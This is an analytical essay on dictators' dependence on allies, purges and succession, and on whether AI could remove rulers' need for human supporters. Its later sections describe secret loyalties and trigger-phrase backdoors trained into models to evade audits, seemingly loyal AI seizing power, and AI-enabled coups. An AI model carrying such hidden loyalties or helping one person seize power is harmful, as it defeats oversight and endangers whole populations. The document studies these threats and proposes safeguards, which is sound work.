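The example fits the story, but nobody can measure a politician's power on such a scale, and small changes in the numbers reverse the result. With a power of 13 instead of 10, Beria would have outweighed the other three together and ruled alone. Boix and Svolik also give a different account of the same history, in which Stalin could rule alone after the purges and did not depend on a balance among his subordinates.

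The model assumes that nobody who has been expelled ever returns. But Deng Xiaoping lost his posts in the 1960s and again in 1976, and still came back to lead China. In the model, the group of three stays together because expulsion is permanent. If 4 could bring back 3 after falling out with 5, helping to expel 3 would be much less risky for 4.

In the model, people's powers also stay fixed, whereas in practice the winners of a struggle often take over the loser's posts and followers. The group that removed Beria did not stay balanced for long. Nikita Khrushchev, who had organised the arrest, used his position in the party to force Malenkov out as prime minister in early 1955.

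### How some dictators escape their allies

*Power Sharing and Leadership Dynamics in Authoritarian Regimes* (Svolik 2009) distinguishes contested dictatorships, in which the dictator's allies can still credibly threaten to remove the dictator, from established ones, in which they no longer can. A dictator can become established through gradual moves, as Sadat did in Egypt, because at each move the allies must decide whether to rebel without knowing whether they would win.

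Each such move is risky for the dictator too. If becoming secure took five of them, each with a 30% chance of provoking a successful rebellion, only about one dictator in six would succeed. Svolik therefore expects established dictators to be rare, but to appear in every kind of dictatorship.

Established dictators tend to lose power for reasons that have little to do with their allies. A foreign invasion removed Saddam Hussein, an uprising removed Gaddafi, and a stroke killed Stalin. This claim is slightly circular, because the best evidence that a dictator's allies could not remove him is that they never did. Ceauşescu had led Romania for 24 years and seemed to have no serious rival, but his generals abandoned him within days once they thought he might lose.

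### Ministers, purges and reshuffles

*The Dictator's Inner Circle* (Francois, Rainer and Trebbi, 2014) uses annual records of the national cabinets of 15 sub-Saharan African countries between 1960 and 2004. Leaders had about a 17% chance of losing power in their first year, and roughly half that in their tenth year if they lasted that long. By contrast, a minister's risk of dismissal typically rose by about 50% between the first and fifth year under the same leader, and in some countries it later fell.

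The rise over time in ministers' risk of losing office is more informative than the fall in leaders' risk, which may only reflect weak leaders leaving early. Ministers who are bad at the job should also tend to leave first, which would make the ministers' risk fall too, as it does in almost every other kind of employment. Their risk rose instead, so experience seems to have made many of these ministers less secure.

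In a model by Francois and colleagues, ministers make contacts in office that would help them mount a coup, especially in senior posts such as defence or the treasury. The leader therefore dismisses them before they have enough contacts. But a minister who could mount a coup may not want to, because success would mean giving up a fairly safe job to lead a new and fragile regime. After a certain point, called a safe date, staying loyal is the better choice and the leader can keep the minister on. The insecurity of newly seized power may therefore deter some people from seizing it.

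A country is run less well when its ruler dismisses ministers as they gain experience. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) describes a related pattern, in which dictators give posts that require competence to political loyalists because this helps the regime survive.

Dismissing officials may not make a ruler safer. *Reshuffles or Dismissals?* (Baturo and Olar, 2026) examines cabinets in dictatorships between 1967 and 2020. At the median, dictators dismissed about one in seven top officials each year and moved another one in seven to a different post. Dictators were more likely to lose power if they dismissed more officials, and less likely if they moved more of them to other posts.

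In Boix and Svolik's terms, dismissals lower b, the reward that the remaining officials can expect for staying loyal, so a challenger can win them over by offering less. Reshuffling officials breaks up their networks but preserves their reward. Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus had eight heads of the security police between 1994 and 2020, and all but one went on to another post, such as defence minister, ambassador or head of a state company. When mass protests surprised the government in 2020, he moved the officials responsible to other posts instead of purging them. The only notable defector was a former culture minister.

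Baturo and Olar control for failed coups and other threats, but acknowledge that they can't be certain the relationship is causal. A dictator who dismisses many people may do so because he already senses danger. Their finding also concerns how a ruler usually manages officials over several years, so it doesn't show that the Iraqi Baathists were wrong to remove two dangerous officers in their first two weeks.

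### Why allies who could resist often do not

A dictator who gains too much power endangers the whole coalition. *Strong elites, weak resistance* (2026) examines why allies who are strong enough to stop this often fail to act together.

Free riding may discourage a dictator's supporters from resisting him. Everyone in the coalition benefits if somebody restrains the dictator, but the person who confronts him risks prison or death. If a general is the only one able to resist, he can't leave it to someone else. If a powerful party could also resist, the general may wait for the party to act while its leaders wait for him. In that case, adding strong allies would make resistance less likely, even though it would have a better chance of succeeding.

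The record of coup attempts since 1946 is consistent with this. Soldiers have attempted fewer coups against dictators with strong ruling parties, and party officials have attempted fewer where the army is strong. Party officials have attempted more where the army relies heavily on armoured vehicles, which are ill-suited to a quick coup. Perhaps these officials acted themselves because they could not count on the soldiers to act for them. But few attempts could also mean that the dictator's allies were content, or that each group feared the other would side with the dictator.

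Kaire (2024), in *Can't coalesce, can't constrain*, argues that conflicting interests can leave elites who seem powerful unable to agree on when or how to challenge a dictator. Others doubt that allies calculate this carefully. Song, in *Trends in Political Science Research*, reviews recent work that stresses routine, chance and decisions that are not rational.

Khrushchev's career shows how much can depend on one ally's choice. In June 1957 most of the full members of the Presidium, as the Politburo was then called, tried to remove him. He insisted that only the larger Central Committee had the power to do so, and Marshal Georgii Zhukov, the defence minister, had military aircraft fly its members to Moscow, where they backed Khrushchev. Four months later, Khrushchev dismissed Zhukov. When his colleagues tried to remove him again in 1964, the army did not help him.

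## Whether AI would free a ruler from needing supporters

Khrushchev would not have needed Marshal Zhukov's help in 1957 if the army's aircraft had flown themselves on his orders. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, who wrote Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, argue that AI could eventually remove this kind of dependence altogether. They make four claims:

- Rulers depend on many other people, who can refuse to help.
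- AI could do those people's work.
- Someone could make the AI loyal to a single person.
- That person could finish replacing people before anyone stopped it.

Rulers have historically depended on supporters. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes the central tension of authoritarian rule as the need to appease elites while repressing citizens, and AI might let a ruler stop appeasing elites. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues, much as Forethought does, that dictators have needed a coalition to run the state and put down uprisings, but would not need one if they had an automated army and police force that followed every order.

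The other three claims are about technology that mostly doesn't exist yet. They all have to be true for a ruler to need nobody, but a ruler could become much safer from supporters even if AI replaced only some of those supporters.

### Open loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

A government or company could openly build AI systems that obey one person, which Forethought calls singular loyalty. In one of its scenarios, an army under pressure from a rival power rushes to buy robots to replace soldiers. It trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, without deciding which takes priority. Nobody involved has to be planning a coup. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson points out that armies have never expected drones to check whether their orders are legal, and that a government could treat robots the same way.

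A secret loyalty is harder to arrange but needs no political permission. The AI appears to serve an institution while working for someone else. Forethought thinks executives of AI companies are the most likely to arrange one. Once AI systems do most of a company's research, an executive could order one generation to build the loyalty into the next, and each generation could pass it on until one runs an army's weapons.

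Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes a wide range of possible loyalties. At one extreme, a system carries out a single planned act when it encounters a phrase chosen by an attacker. Such a system might behave perfectly in every test that didn't include the phrase. At the other extreme, a system constantly judges for itself how best to help its principal, the person it secretly serves.

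There is already some evidence that people can build such systems. Kwon and colleagues, in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, report that researchers can train simple secret loyalties into publicly available models, and that these loyalties escape black-box audits, in which the auditor can only question a model and read its answers. The paper also mentions a leading commercial model that consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. But people noticed that behavior, and deferring to someone's opinions is very different from helping that person overthrow a government.

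Forethought's third worry is exclusive access, in which a few people have much more capable AI than anyone else. They could use it to break into military systems, design weapons or outmanoeuvre political opponents. Davidson is less sure that exclusive access alone would be enough. Its most obvious use would be working out how to get AI systems loyal to them into the army and the government. If they skipped that step, they would have to build a separate force in secret, which depends on much stronger assumptions about what AI can do.

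Davidson suggests that a plotter could succeed with the loyalty of only 10% of machines if the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis. He draws on Naunihal Singh's argument in *Seizing Power* that coups succeed when soldiers come to believe that everyone else has already accepted the new leader. A small force can create that belief by quickly occupying the right buildings.

This argument is about taking power, but keeping it is harder. In the first hours of a coup, κ, the share of power needed to hold office, may be very low because nearly everyone stands aside. Governing requires a larger share, because idle machines don't guard the border or supply electricity. The new ruler would have to take command of the idle 90%, and whoever controlled them would have bargaining power.

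### What AI does to the balance of power

In Boix and Svolik's model, a ruler with a share λ of all power needs allies who hold the rest of κ, the share required to rule. Suppose again that κ is 0.6. If AI raises λ from 0.1 to 0.35, the fraction of allies who must defect to bring the ruler down, ρ*, doubles from 0.4 to 0.8. Once λ passes 0.4, no coalition can replace the ruler, and once it passes 0.6, the ruler needs no allies at all.

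AI would protect a ruler from being replaced by insiders well before it could do all of their work. In the period between, insiders could still quit and leave the country without a working government, so the ruler would have to give them something to stay.

Machines also help a ruler far more when they replace supporters than when they are added alongside them. Suppose a ruler has 10 of a country's 100 units of power. If everyone else keeps their power, the ruler needs machines worth another 125 units to reach a λ of 0.6, which is more power than the whole country had before. But if machines take over the work of supporters who held 50 units, that alone brings λ to 0.6, because the ruler gains each unit that the supporters lose.

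AI that other people control has the opposite effect. If AI gives this ruler another 50 units and everyone else none, λ rises to 0.4. If AI also gives everyone else a combined 50 units, λ rises only to 0.3.

The juntas in Acemoglu and colleagues' model are even more sensitive. In a group whose members have powers of 3, 4, 5, 10 and 20, nobody can safely expel anyone, partly because the strongest member has slightly less than half the total of 42. If machines under the strongest member's command replace the weakest member, the powers become 4, 5, 10 and 23, and the strongest member can expel everyone else. Taking over a little more than a third of the weakest member's power would have been enough.

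If the second-strongest member commanded the same machines instead, the powers would be 4, 5, 13 and 20, and all four members would keep their places. The outcome in this example depends more on who commands the machines than on how powerful they are.

Nobody can measure power this precisely, so these figures only illustrate the direction of the effect. Both models also assume that machines bring no new people into politics, which is doubtful.

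### The people whom machines would still need

AI has advanced much faster at work done on a computer than at physical work. The best systems already do expert work in programming and mathematics, but no army has robots that could hold a city. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour and that mass production could bring this below $1. But robots would still need to become much more capable before they could match people at every physical task.

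Governments have so far mostly given AI to their existing staff. In December 2025, for example, the US Defense Department offered Google's Gemini to about three million people, who kept their jobs. Albania named an AI system called Diella as its minister for public procurement in September 2025, but the prime minister remained formally responsible for it.

A ruler might therefore be able to do without planners, analysts and censors years before doing without soldiers and electricians. That could still matter a good deal, because insiders removed about two-thirds of the dictators in Svolik's count, and few of those insiders were ordinary soldiers. If AI systems passed the ruler's orders directly to each company of troops, a general would have more trouble turning a division against the ruler, though the troops would still have to be willing to obey.

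Automation would also create new insiders. A ruler who depended on AI would need engineers to maintain it, suppliers to replace its chips, and a few people with the access to change it or shut it down. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) argues that AI increases what a state can do but makes its leaders dependent on AI agents and the companies that provide them. Officials might still sign decisions while the computer systems determined which ones were possible.

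These people would have very different kinds of leverage. A chip supplier can refuse to sell new chips, but the old ones may run for years. The most advanced chips come mainly from factories in Taiwan, so the refusal could come from abroad, where the ruler's police can't reach. Someone who can shut the system down has immediate leverage, and would be more like a member of a small junta than one of Boix and Svolik's many minor notables.

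Forethought would probably reply that AI could replace the engineers too. It expects AI development to be one of the first kinds of work that companies automate with AI, because they have strong commercial reasons to do so. A company might then have only a few senior people, in command of a very large AI workforce.

Another obstacle, Davidson argues, is that a modern army would use hundreds of different AI systems in many kinds of equipment, not one model copied into identical robots. Making all these systems answer to one person without any reviewer noticing could be extremely hard. He thinks this may be reason enough to doubt that an AI company could carry out a coup.

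Replacing a hundred generals with ten engineers wouldn't necessarily make a ruler safer. Engineers have no troops, and most have no experience of plotting, but a smaller group can agree on a plan more easily, and each member would know that the ruler could not govern without them. The ruler would be in most danger if the engineers could also give orders to the AI systems, because they could then take power as well as withhold their help.

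### Whether AI would obey one person

Some AI companies already train their models to refuse this kind of order. Anthropic trains its AI system, Claude, on a document it calls a constitution. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes a passage from it that compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. The passage tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself."

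If this training worked, and armies used such models, AI would restore the check that automation removes. The check might even be stronger than before, because a general can threaten a reluctant soldier or find a more willing one, but every copy of a model would refuse for the same reasons.

It is a fragile safeguard, though. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) acknowledges that some of the company's specialised models don't fully fit it, and a model that controlled weapons would presumably be specialised. Anthropic can also rewrite the document. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thezvi thinks it is far too early to make the document hard to amend, because it is at best a second draft and circumstances will change quickly. That is sensible, but it leaves company executives, the people Forethought is most worried about, able to change the rule. The rule also doesn't stop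 a ruler from using another company's models.

The US government has already contested such limits. In February 2026 the Defense Department pressed Anthropic to allow any lawful use of Claude. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Donald Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic's rival OpenAI soon agreed to supply the department with its models, under terms that it said included similar limits.

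This dispute tested whether an AI supplier could refuse a government, though nobody involved was attempting a coup. Anthropic refused publicly, which a lone officer can seldom do. But the government had other suppliers and ways to punish Anthropic for refusing. Suppliers would be a much stronger check if they all held to the same limits.

Training AI to obey the law would stop a colonel more reliably than a president. A colonel who sends tanks to the palace is plainly breaking the law, but a president who ignores a court order during an emergency may have lawyers who claim the order is void. Forethought admits it isn't clear what an AI system should do when authorities disagree about what is legal. Davidson suggests the system could predict how the highest court would rule if its judges were acting in good faith. That might work for most disputes, but somebody would still have to decide beforehand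 what counts as good faith.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that machines would not be loyal in the human sense, and that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. AI agents have no feelings to appeal to, and no court can imprison them. AI would also leave many citizens redundant and angry.

A machine without loyalty might still obey a ruler, but the worry that the ruler couldn't punish it has some merit. In Boix and Svolik's model, a ruler keeps an ally loyal with a reward and the threat of a penalty. A ruler can use neither on a machine, and must rely on whoever trained it to have done so correctly. If the training went wrong, the ruler could only try to retrain the system or shut it down.

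### When the ruler cannot check the machines

A usurper who stages a coup with AI systems that only appear loyal could end up putting those systems in power instead, as in a scenario from Forethought. Davidson points out that unsolved alignment problems offer little protection against a coup, because the usurper might discover them only afterwards.

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, hoped that this danger would deter plotters. If an AI company can train a model to hide its loyalty to the chief executive, the executive should worry that the model is also hiding something from the company. The heads of AI companies already live quite well, and even one who was 95% sure of the model would be taking a 5% chance of a disaster that would harm them too.

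Davidson was not convinced. He replied that the company would have taught the model to pass outsiders' tests and could keep better tests of its own that the model had never seen. He also expects people to be able to build secret loyalties into AI systems before those systems can conceal their own goals unaided, because deceiving inspectors is far easier with the help of a huge research effort.

He conceded that a plotter would want to push the company's AI into the army faster than its rivals' AI. Someone who took misalignment seriously would hesitate to do that. But this worry restrains only people who believe in the danger, and a person willing to stage a coup may be unusually confident.

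A ruler could try to have the machines checked, but would then have to trust the checkers. If the checkers are human experts, the ruler again depends on people who could refuse to help or lie. If they are AI systems from the same source, they may share whatever is wrong with the machines they check. Forethought similarly argues that if a government put all its AI development into one project, its audits would be unreliable because the AI systems doing the auditing might have secret loyalties themselves.

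Davidson suggests that a democracy could protect itself by having one company's AI control a military robot and another company's AI able to shut the robot down. A dictator could use the same arrangement to guard against a disloyal system. But it would work only if the two systems were independent, and the dictator would then need both suppliers.

Usurpers have long had to choose between allies who cannot trust them and allies powerful enough to remove them. A ruler who used AI would face a similar choice between keeping experts who could sabotage the machines and relying on machines that nobody could check. Relying on unchecked machines might protect the ruler from generals, but the machines themselves could still be a serious danger.

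### Whether supporters would act first

Supporters who expect machines to replace them have little reason to stay loyal. According to Boix and Svolik, when power shifts sharply towards a ruler who still needs allies, the old division of benefits may no longer hold, because the ruler has less to fear from breaking it. Unless the two sides agree on new terms, the ruler cheats whenever possible and the allies stay only until a better challenger appears. Boix and Svolik expect countries in this state to be unstable and to change leaders often.

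A rough calculation suggests when the danger would be greatest. In the model, supporters rebel if a challenger offers them more than ρ*(r + b), where r is the reward for loyalty and b is the punishment for a failed rebellion. Suppose that κ is 0.6 and that r and b are both 1 at first. When supporters learn that machines will soon replace them, r falls to zero.

| Stage | Ruler's share, λ | Reward, b | Fraction who must defect, ρ* | Offer needed to start a rebellion |
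|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters suspect nothing | 0.10 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Supporters learn of the plan | 0.10 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| A few machines in place | 0.20 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Most machines in place | 0.35 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Ruler past the limit | above 0.40 | 0 | – | no rebellion can succeed |

The ruler is in most danger after the allies learn that machines will replace them but before the machines arrive. The ruler's security returns to its original level only when λ reaches 0.35, just below the point at which the allies can no longer replace the ruler. This calculation goes beyond the original model, which assumes that allies don't anticipate changes in λ. A ruler could also make up for the allies' lost reward with harsher punishment, perhaps using AI to find plotters.

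Promising supporters a generous pension probably wouldn't help much. The promise would cost little if AI made the ruler rich, but nobody could enforce it once the machines were in place. Supporters who understood this would want something they could keep, such as control over some of the machines, which would defeat the purpose of replacing them.

Acemoglu and colleagues' model gives less reason to expect an early revolt. Suppose that the members with powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10 see that the member with 20 is about to replace the weakest of them with machines. The three weakest can expel the strongest only if the member with 10 helps, and they would then expel that member too. The member with 10 loses either way, and so has no reason to help unless losing to a dictator with an army of machines seems worse than losing to three colleagues.

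A ruler who kept an AI's loyalty secret could get through the dangerous period, since supporters who suspect nothing have no new reason to rebel. But Davidson thinks hiding the loyalty would be risky as well as technically hard. Someone might invent a better test for hidden loyalties five years later and run it on a stored copy of the model. Records of the training data might survive, and employees might examine the model in ways the plotter had not expected. Before starting, a plotter would need to be confident that none of these would expose the plan.

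Gradual replacement needs less secrecy. An army that buys automated supply lorries one year and automated sentries the next gives its officers no obvious moment to revolt, and each purchase may make military sense. Officers may also wait for someone else to object, as allies often do when a dictator gathers power. In the earlier example, about one dictator in six survived five moves that each carried a 30% risk. If AI reduced the number of moves to two, at the same risk each, about half would survive. But two large moves would probably be riskier than two small ones, so the gain would be smaller.

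Sitting leaders also have the advantage that they can do much of this openly. A president can claim that military AI should obey the commander-in-chief, and can dismiss officials who object. Davidson therefore thinks that a president might not need secret loyalties. Zhu's figures give this some support, because most autocoup attempts succeeded without advanced AI. But leaders probably attempt autocoups mostly when they expect to succeed, and extending a term is much easier than making every general unnecessary.

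A president who acts openly also gives opponents time to organise. Legislators, judges and officers can all see who will command the new machines, and most of them stand to lose by it. Forethought wants governments to use this time to set rules while the machines are still few. It recommends that no one person control enough military AI to stage a coup, that orders to large groups of autonomous weapons require approval from several officials, and that armies buy from several independent developers. In Boix and Svolik's terms, these rules would keep λ low as machines replaced people. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader might remove many of these safeguards. But it argues that a leader acting alone could not remove all of them, and that some leaders would consider seizing power only if they saw a clear opportunity, which the safeguards could deny them.

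Davidson puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at roughly 10%, a number he calls "very made up". He reached it by supposing that a couple of the necessary steps each had about a 40% chance, which would give 16%, and then wondered whether to count the presidential and corporate routes separately and add them. The estimate mostly shows that someone who has studied the question closely thinks the chance of a coup is low but far from negligible.

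He considers the risk much higher in countries such as China and Russia, where the leader already has most of the necessary power. The models support this. If κ is 0.6, allies can no longer replace a ruler whose λ reaches 0.4. A ruler who starts at 0.1 has to gain 0.3 and might be vulnerable for years. A ruler who starts at 0.3 has to gain only 0.1, so supporters would have far less time to notice and act.

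## Succession, and whether AI would end it

A ruler whom no supporter could overthrow would still grow old and die. The prospect of death also weakens rulers while they are alive, because the people around them begin to plan for it. Jørgen Møller, who studies royal successions, writes on OUPblog that Elizabeth I of England hesitated to name an heir. She told the Scottish ambassador that the English always disliked the present government and "have their eyes fixed upon the person who is next ...".

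### Why an heir is both useful and dangerous

Suppose a dictator is 75 and has no heir. His generals can expect a struggle when he dies, and the winner may get rid of the losers. However well he pays them now, he can't promise that anyone will keep paying them after his death, so some may decide it is safer to seize power first. Most of his supporters would rather keep the regime going, but they don't know whom to gather around. Kokkonen and Sundell (2014), in *Delivering Stability*, call this the coordination problem.

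Naming an heir solves that problem but creates another, because the heir gains more than anyone else from the ruler's death and can build a following while waiting for it. The political scientist John Herz called this the crown-prince problem in 1952. *After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022) describes a recent example from Kazakhstan. Nursultan Nazarbayev handed the presidency to his chosen successor, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, in 2019, but kept much of his power as chairman of the Security Council. During mass protests in January 2022, Tokayev forced him out of that post and arrested the intelligence chief, a Nazarbayev ally.

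The economist Gordon Tullock argued in 1987 that a ruler's eldest son makes the safest heir, because he is young enough to wait. As a rough illustration, suppose the ruler will live another 15 years. A son with 40 years left to live will rule for 25 of them if he waits. A coup with an even chance of success would give him 40 years or nothing, an average of 20, so he does better to wait. A brother with 20 years left would rule for only 5 if he waited, but the same coup would give him an average of 10.

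### What happened in European monarchies

Kokkonen and Sundell tested Tullock's argument on 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. These states had three main ways of choosing a new monarch. Under primogeniture, the eldest son inherited. Under agnatic seniority, which was common in the early Slavic states, the throne went to the eldest brother. In elective monarchies, leading nobles chose the monarch, usually from one royal family.

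| | Primogeniture | Election | Agnatic seniority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of monarchs | 451 | 386 | 124 |
| Share deposed | 16% | 49% | 57% |
| Average reign, in years | 21.6 | 12.4 | 9.1 |
| Average age gap between monarch and successor, in years | 22.3 | 15.3 | 9.6 |

Monarchs count as deposed in these figures if domestic enemies murdered them or forced them to abdicate, or if they died in a civil war. The study also includes monarchs removed by foreign enemies, but they do not count as deposed.

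Kokkonen and Sundell find that a monarch's hazard of deposition is still 63% lower under primogeniture than under election after they control for the date, parliaments, religion, foreign threats and the age of the state. They control for the date because primogeniture spread gradually, so these gaps might otherwise only reflect Europe becoming calmer over the centuries. When they compare only monarchs of the same country, the hazard is about 65% lower under primogeniture than under election, and about two and a half times as high under agnatic seniority as under election. They conclude that a ruler is safer with no clear heir than with one of a similar age.

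The study may overstate the benefit. Kings who were already secure may have found it easier to impose primogeniture, and comparing a country with its own past doesn't rule this out, because a king could have changed the law in a period of unusual strength. Kokkonen and Sundell also count a succession law only if at least one new monarch took the throne under it and survived the first year, so a primogeniture law that failed at once would not count against primogeniture.

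Kokkonen and Sundell's *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe* avoids part of this difficulty by examining what happened after monarchs died naturally, in 28 states over 800 years. Natural deaths can happen to strong or weak kings, in peaceful or troubled years, so a rise in civil wars after such deaths is good evidence that successions themselves cause wars. They find a substantial rise, which is smaller where the eldest son inherited.

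Settled succession also seems to have helped states survive in the long run. Of the 19 states that practised primogeniture throughout, 10 still existed in 1800 and foreign enemies had conquered only one. None of the 11 states that never adopted it survived, and nine were conquered. In the first two or three centuries, however, primogeniture seems to have made it more likely that foreigners would depose a monarch, perhaps because it put children and incompetents on the throne.

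A usurper can't easily copy this arrangement, because primogeniture works only if everyone expects everyone else to accept the eldest son. Oliver Cromwell, who had dissolved the English parliament by force in 1653, left power to his eldest surviving son, Richard, in 1658. Richard had no following in the army, which removed him within nine months, and the monarchy returned in 1660. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz give two modern cases in which the prospect of a family succession turned the elite against a ruler. In Egypt, many observers think Hosni Mubarak's plans to hand power to his son Gamal contributed to his fall in 2011. In Zimbabwe, the army removed Robert Mugabe when he seemed to be preparing for his wife, Grace, to succeed him.

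### Alexander and the Mongols

Alexander fell ill in Babylon in June 323 BC and died within about two weeks, aged 32. His nearest male relative was a half-brother, Arrhidaeus, whom ancient writers describe as mentally impaired. Alexander's wife Roxana was pregnant. The infantry wanted Arrhidaeus as king and the cavalry commanders wanted to wait for the child, so the two sides agreed to have both as kings, with a general named Perdiccas as regent. Neither king could rule, and the regent's own officers killed him within three years. Rivals had murdered both kings by about 309 BC, and a few years later the leading generals began to call themselves kings.

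Unlike Alexander, Genghis Khan named an heir, his third son Ögedei, while he was alive to enforce the choice. After Genghis died in 1227, Ögedei took over peacefully and the conquests continued. An assembly of princes and nobles chose each later ruler from among Genghis's descendants, much as nobles did in Europe's elective monarchies, and the number of candidates grew with every generation. Ögedei's death in 1241 led to a regency of nearly five years, and in 1251 the branch of the family that won the throne killed many members of the losing branches. When the new ruler died in 1259, two of Genghis's grandsons, Kublai and Ariq Böke, each held an assembly and claimed the throne. Kublai won the war that followed, but he never controlled the western half of the empire.

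Møller attributes the collapse of Alexander's and Genghis Khan's empires to succession conflicts. The timing clearly fits, but succession may not be the whole cause. Both empires were so large that a provincial governor could hardly have avoided becoming semi-independent, and by 1262 the Mongol rulers of Russia and Persia were fighting each other over pastures and tax revenue in the Caucasus. Alexander's empire broke up at its first succession, while Genghis Khan's lasted until its fourth, more than thirty years after he died. Even then, most of the pieces stayed in his family, and Kublai's dynasty ruled China until 1368.

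### Regimes that outlive their dictators

Modern dictatorships usually survive the dictator's death. In *When Dictators Die*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016) examined all 79 autocratic leaders who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. Their summary in Good Authority, *What happens when ailing dictators die?*, reports that the regime was still in place a year later in 87% of cases and five years later in 76%, compared with 43% and 32% after other kinds of exit. Coups occurred in the year of the leader's death in only 6% of cases.

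The succession in Uzbekistan followed this pattern when Islam Karimov died in 2016. He had ruled since independence in 1991 without naming an heir. Under the constitution, power should have passed to the chairman of the Senate, but it went to the prime minister, Shavkat Mirziyoyev, and nobody fought over it. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz explain that such successions are calm because the people around a dying dictator have already chosen to support the regime, and all of them could lose their privileges if they fell out with each other.

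Comparing natural deaths with other exits makes them look more harmless than they are. Revolts and coups often succeed because a regime is already collapsing, so few regimes survive them. A better comparison is between the year after a death and an ordinary year in a similar regime, and the published figures allow a rough version of this. About 13% of the regimes fell within a year of the leader's death. Of those that remained, about 13% fell over the next four years, or a little over 3% a year. Regimes were therefore about four times as likely to fall in the first year as in each later one. Some of that gap must arise because the weakest regimes fell first, but a leader's death does seem to put a regime at real risk for a short time.

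The risk is also higher when a ruler has made everything depend on one person. In the same study, 22% of highly personalised dictatorships collapsed when the leader died, compared with 6% of those with a strong party or other institutions. Dictators who die in office have also usually had time to prepare their regimes for it. They had ruled for 16 years on average, while most of the coup leaders in Zhu's data were gone within five. The calm in Tashkent after Karimov's death is therefore weak evidence of what would have happened if he had died in his second year.

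### How long dictators would last if they didn't age

Anders Sandberg tried to estimate how much longer dictators would rule if they stopped ageing (interview in Wiblin and Harris, 2018, *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*). He fitted a Cox model to data on political leaders, then removed the effect of age on their chance of losing power. In the model, this added about four years to the average authoritarian leader's rule of about 12 years. Sandberg's explanation is that few dictators stay in power long enough for age to matter, because the people around them usually remove them first.

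This was an informal model, and an average is a poor guide to the rulers who cause most concern. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz find that, since the Cold War, death in office was the most common way for dictators who had ruled for at least 20 years to leave power, accounting for 31% of exits. The share was 50% for those who had also concentrated power in their own hands and reached the age of 65. The average age of dictators has also risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, according to Jacob Nyrup of the University of Oslo, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55.

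Sandberg's result also depends on the other risks to a dictator staying the same. Suppose, for simplicity, that a dictator's yearly risk of losing power is constant. An average rule of 12 years then means a risk of about 8.3% a year, and an average of 16 years without ageing means about 6.3%, so ageing adds about 2 percentage points. Now suppose that AI removes nine-tenths of the other risks.

| | Ruler ages | Ruler does not age |
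|---|---|---|
| Other risks as now | 12 years | 16 years |
| Other risks cut by nine-tenths | about 37 years | 160 years |

Ending ageing adds 4 years in the first row and more than 120 in the second. The figure of 37 is probably too high, since the risk from ageing rises steeply in old age, but a lower figure would only widen the gap. Sandberg's estimate is reassuring if dictators still have to fear their generals, but much less so if AI has already removed that threat.

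An ageless ruler's heir would also have less reason to wait. Tullock's eldest son waits because he expects to outlive his father. If neither of them ages, he could wait forever, and even a coup with poor odds might look better. An ageless ruler would therefore probably do best to have no heir. Supporters might accept that, since they would expect the same ruler to keep rewarding them, but an accident or assassination could then leave the regime unprepared.

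### Whether a new ruler changes what the regime wants

A regime can survive its leader's death and still change its goals. In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) argues that succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Killing by the Soviet state fell sharply after Stalin died, and China began to move towards a market economy after Mao Zedong died. In extracts from the chapter that he posted on Econlib (2005), Caplan concludes that the great technological danger is "anything that helps solve the problem of succession". He has estimated an 80% chance that an immortal Stalin would still be ruling Russia.

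The historical details fit this claim only partly. In a 2022 interview with The Diplomat, *Elite Power Struggles After Stalin and Mao*, the scholar Joseph Torigian points out that Hua Guofeng, who succeeded Mao, already supported the main early reforms. Deng Xiaoping pushed Hua aside with the help of greater revolutionary prestige and close ties to the army. In *A Hard Act to Follow* (2023), Torigian also disputes the view that Khrushchev and Deng rose because they were reformers. If he is right, the succession struggles did not select the candidates with the most appealing policies. But Hua's support for the reforms arguably helps Caplan, because it suggests that China would have changed course after Mao whoever had won.

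Evidence from other dictatorships gives some support to the idea that a new leader brings milder rule. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz find that repression tends to ease in the five years after a dictator leaves, and eases most when the dictator had ruled for 20 years or more. They caution that repression usually rises towards the end of such long reigns, so part of the improvement may be a return to normal. North Korea is a counterexample, since the Kim family passed power from father to son in 1994 and 2011 with no lasting liberalisation either time.

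Caplan's claim and the evidence on dying dictators are therefore compatible. The ruling group usually keeps power after a dictator dies, but its aims can change considerably. Sadat inherited an alliance with the Soviet Union and a war with Israel, and had ended both by the end of the 1970s. Someone who wanted to fix a society's values for centuries would have to prevent changes in the ruling group's aims as well as its loss of power. Living longer would not be enough, because people also change their own minds.

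### Storing a ruler's goals

Thomas Hobbes thought a right of succession would give states the "artificial eternity of life" they needed (Kokkonen and Sundell, *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death*). Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AI could make this eternity much more literal. They assume the existence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, and think an institution with no serious rivals could use it to pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years. They argue that this is feasible, but say little about how likely it is.

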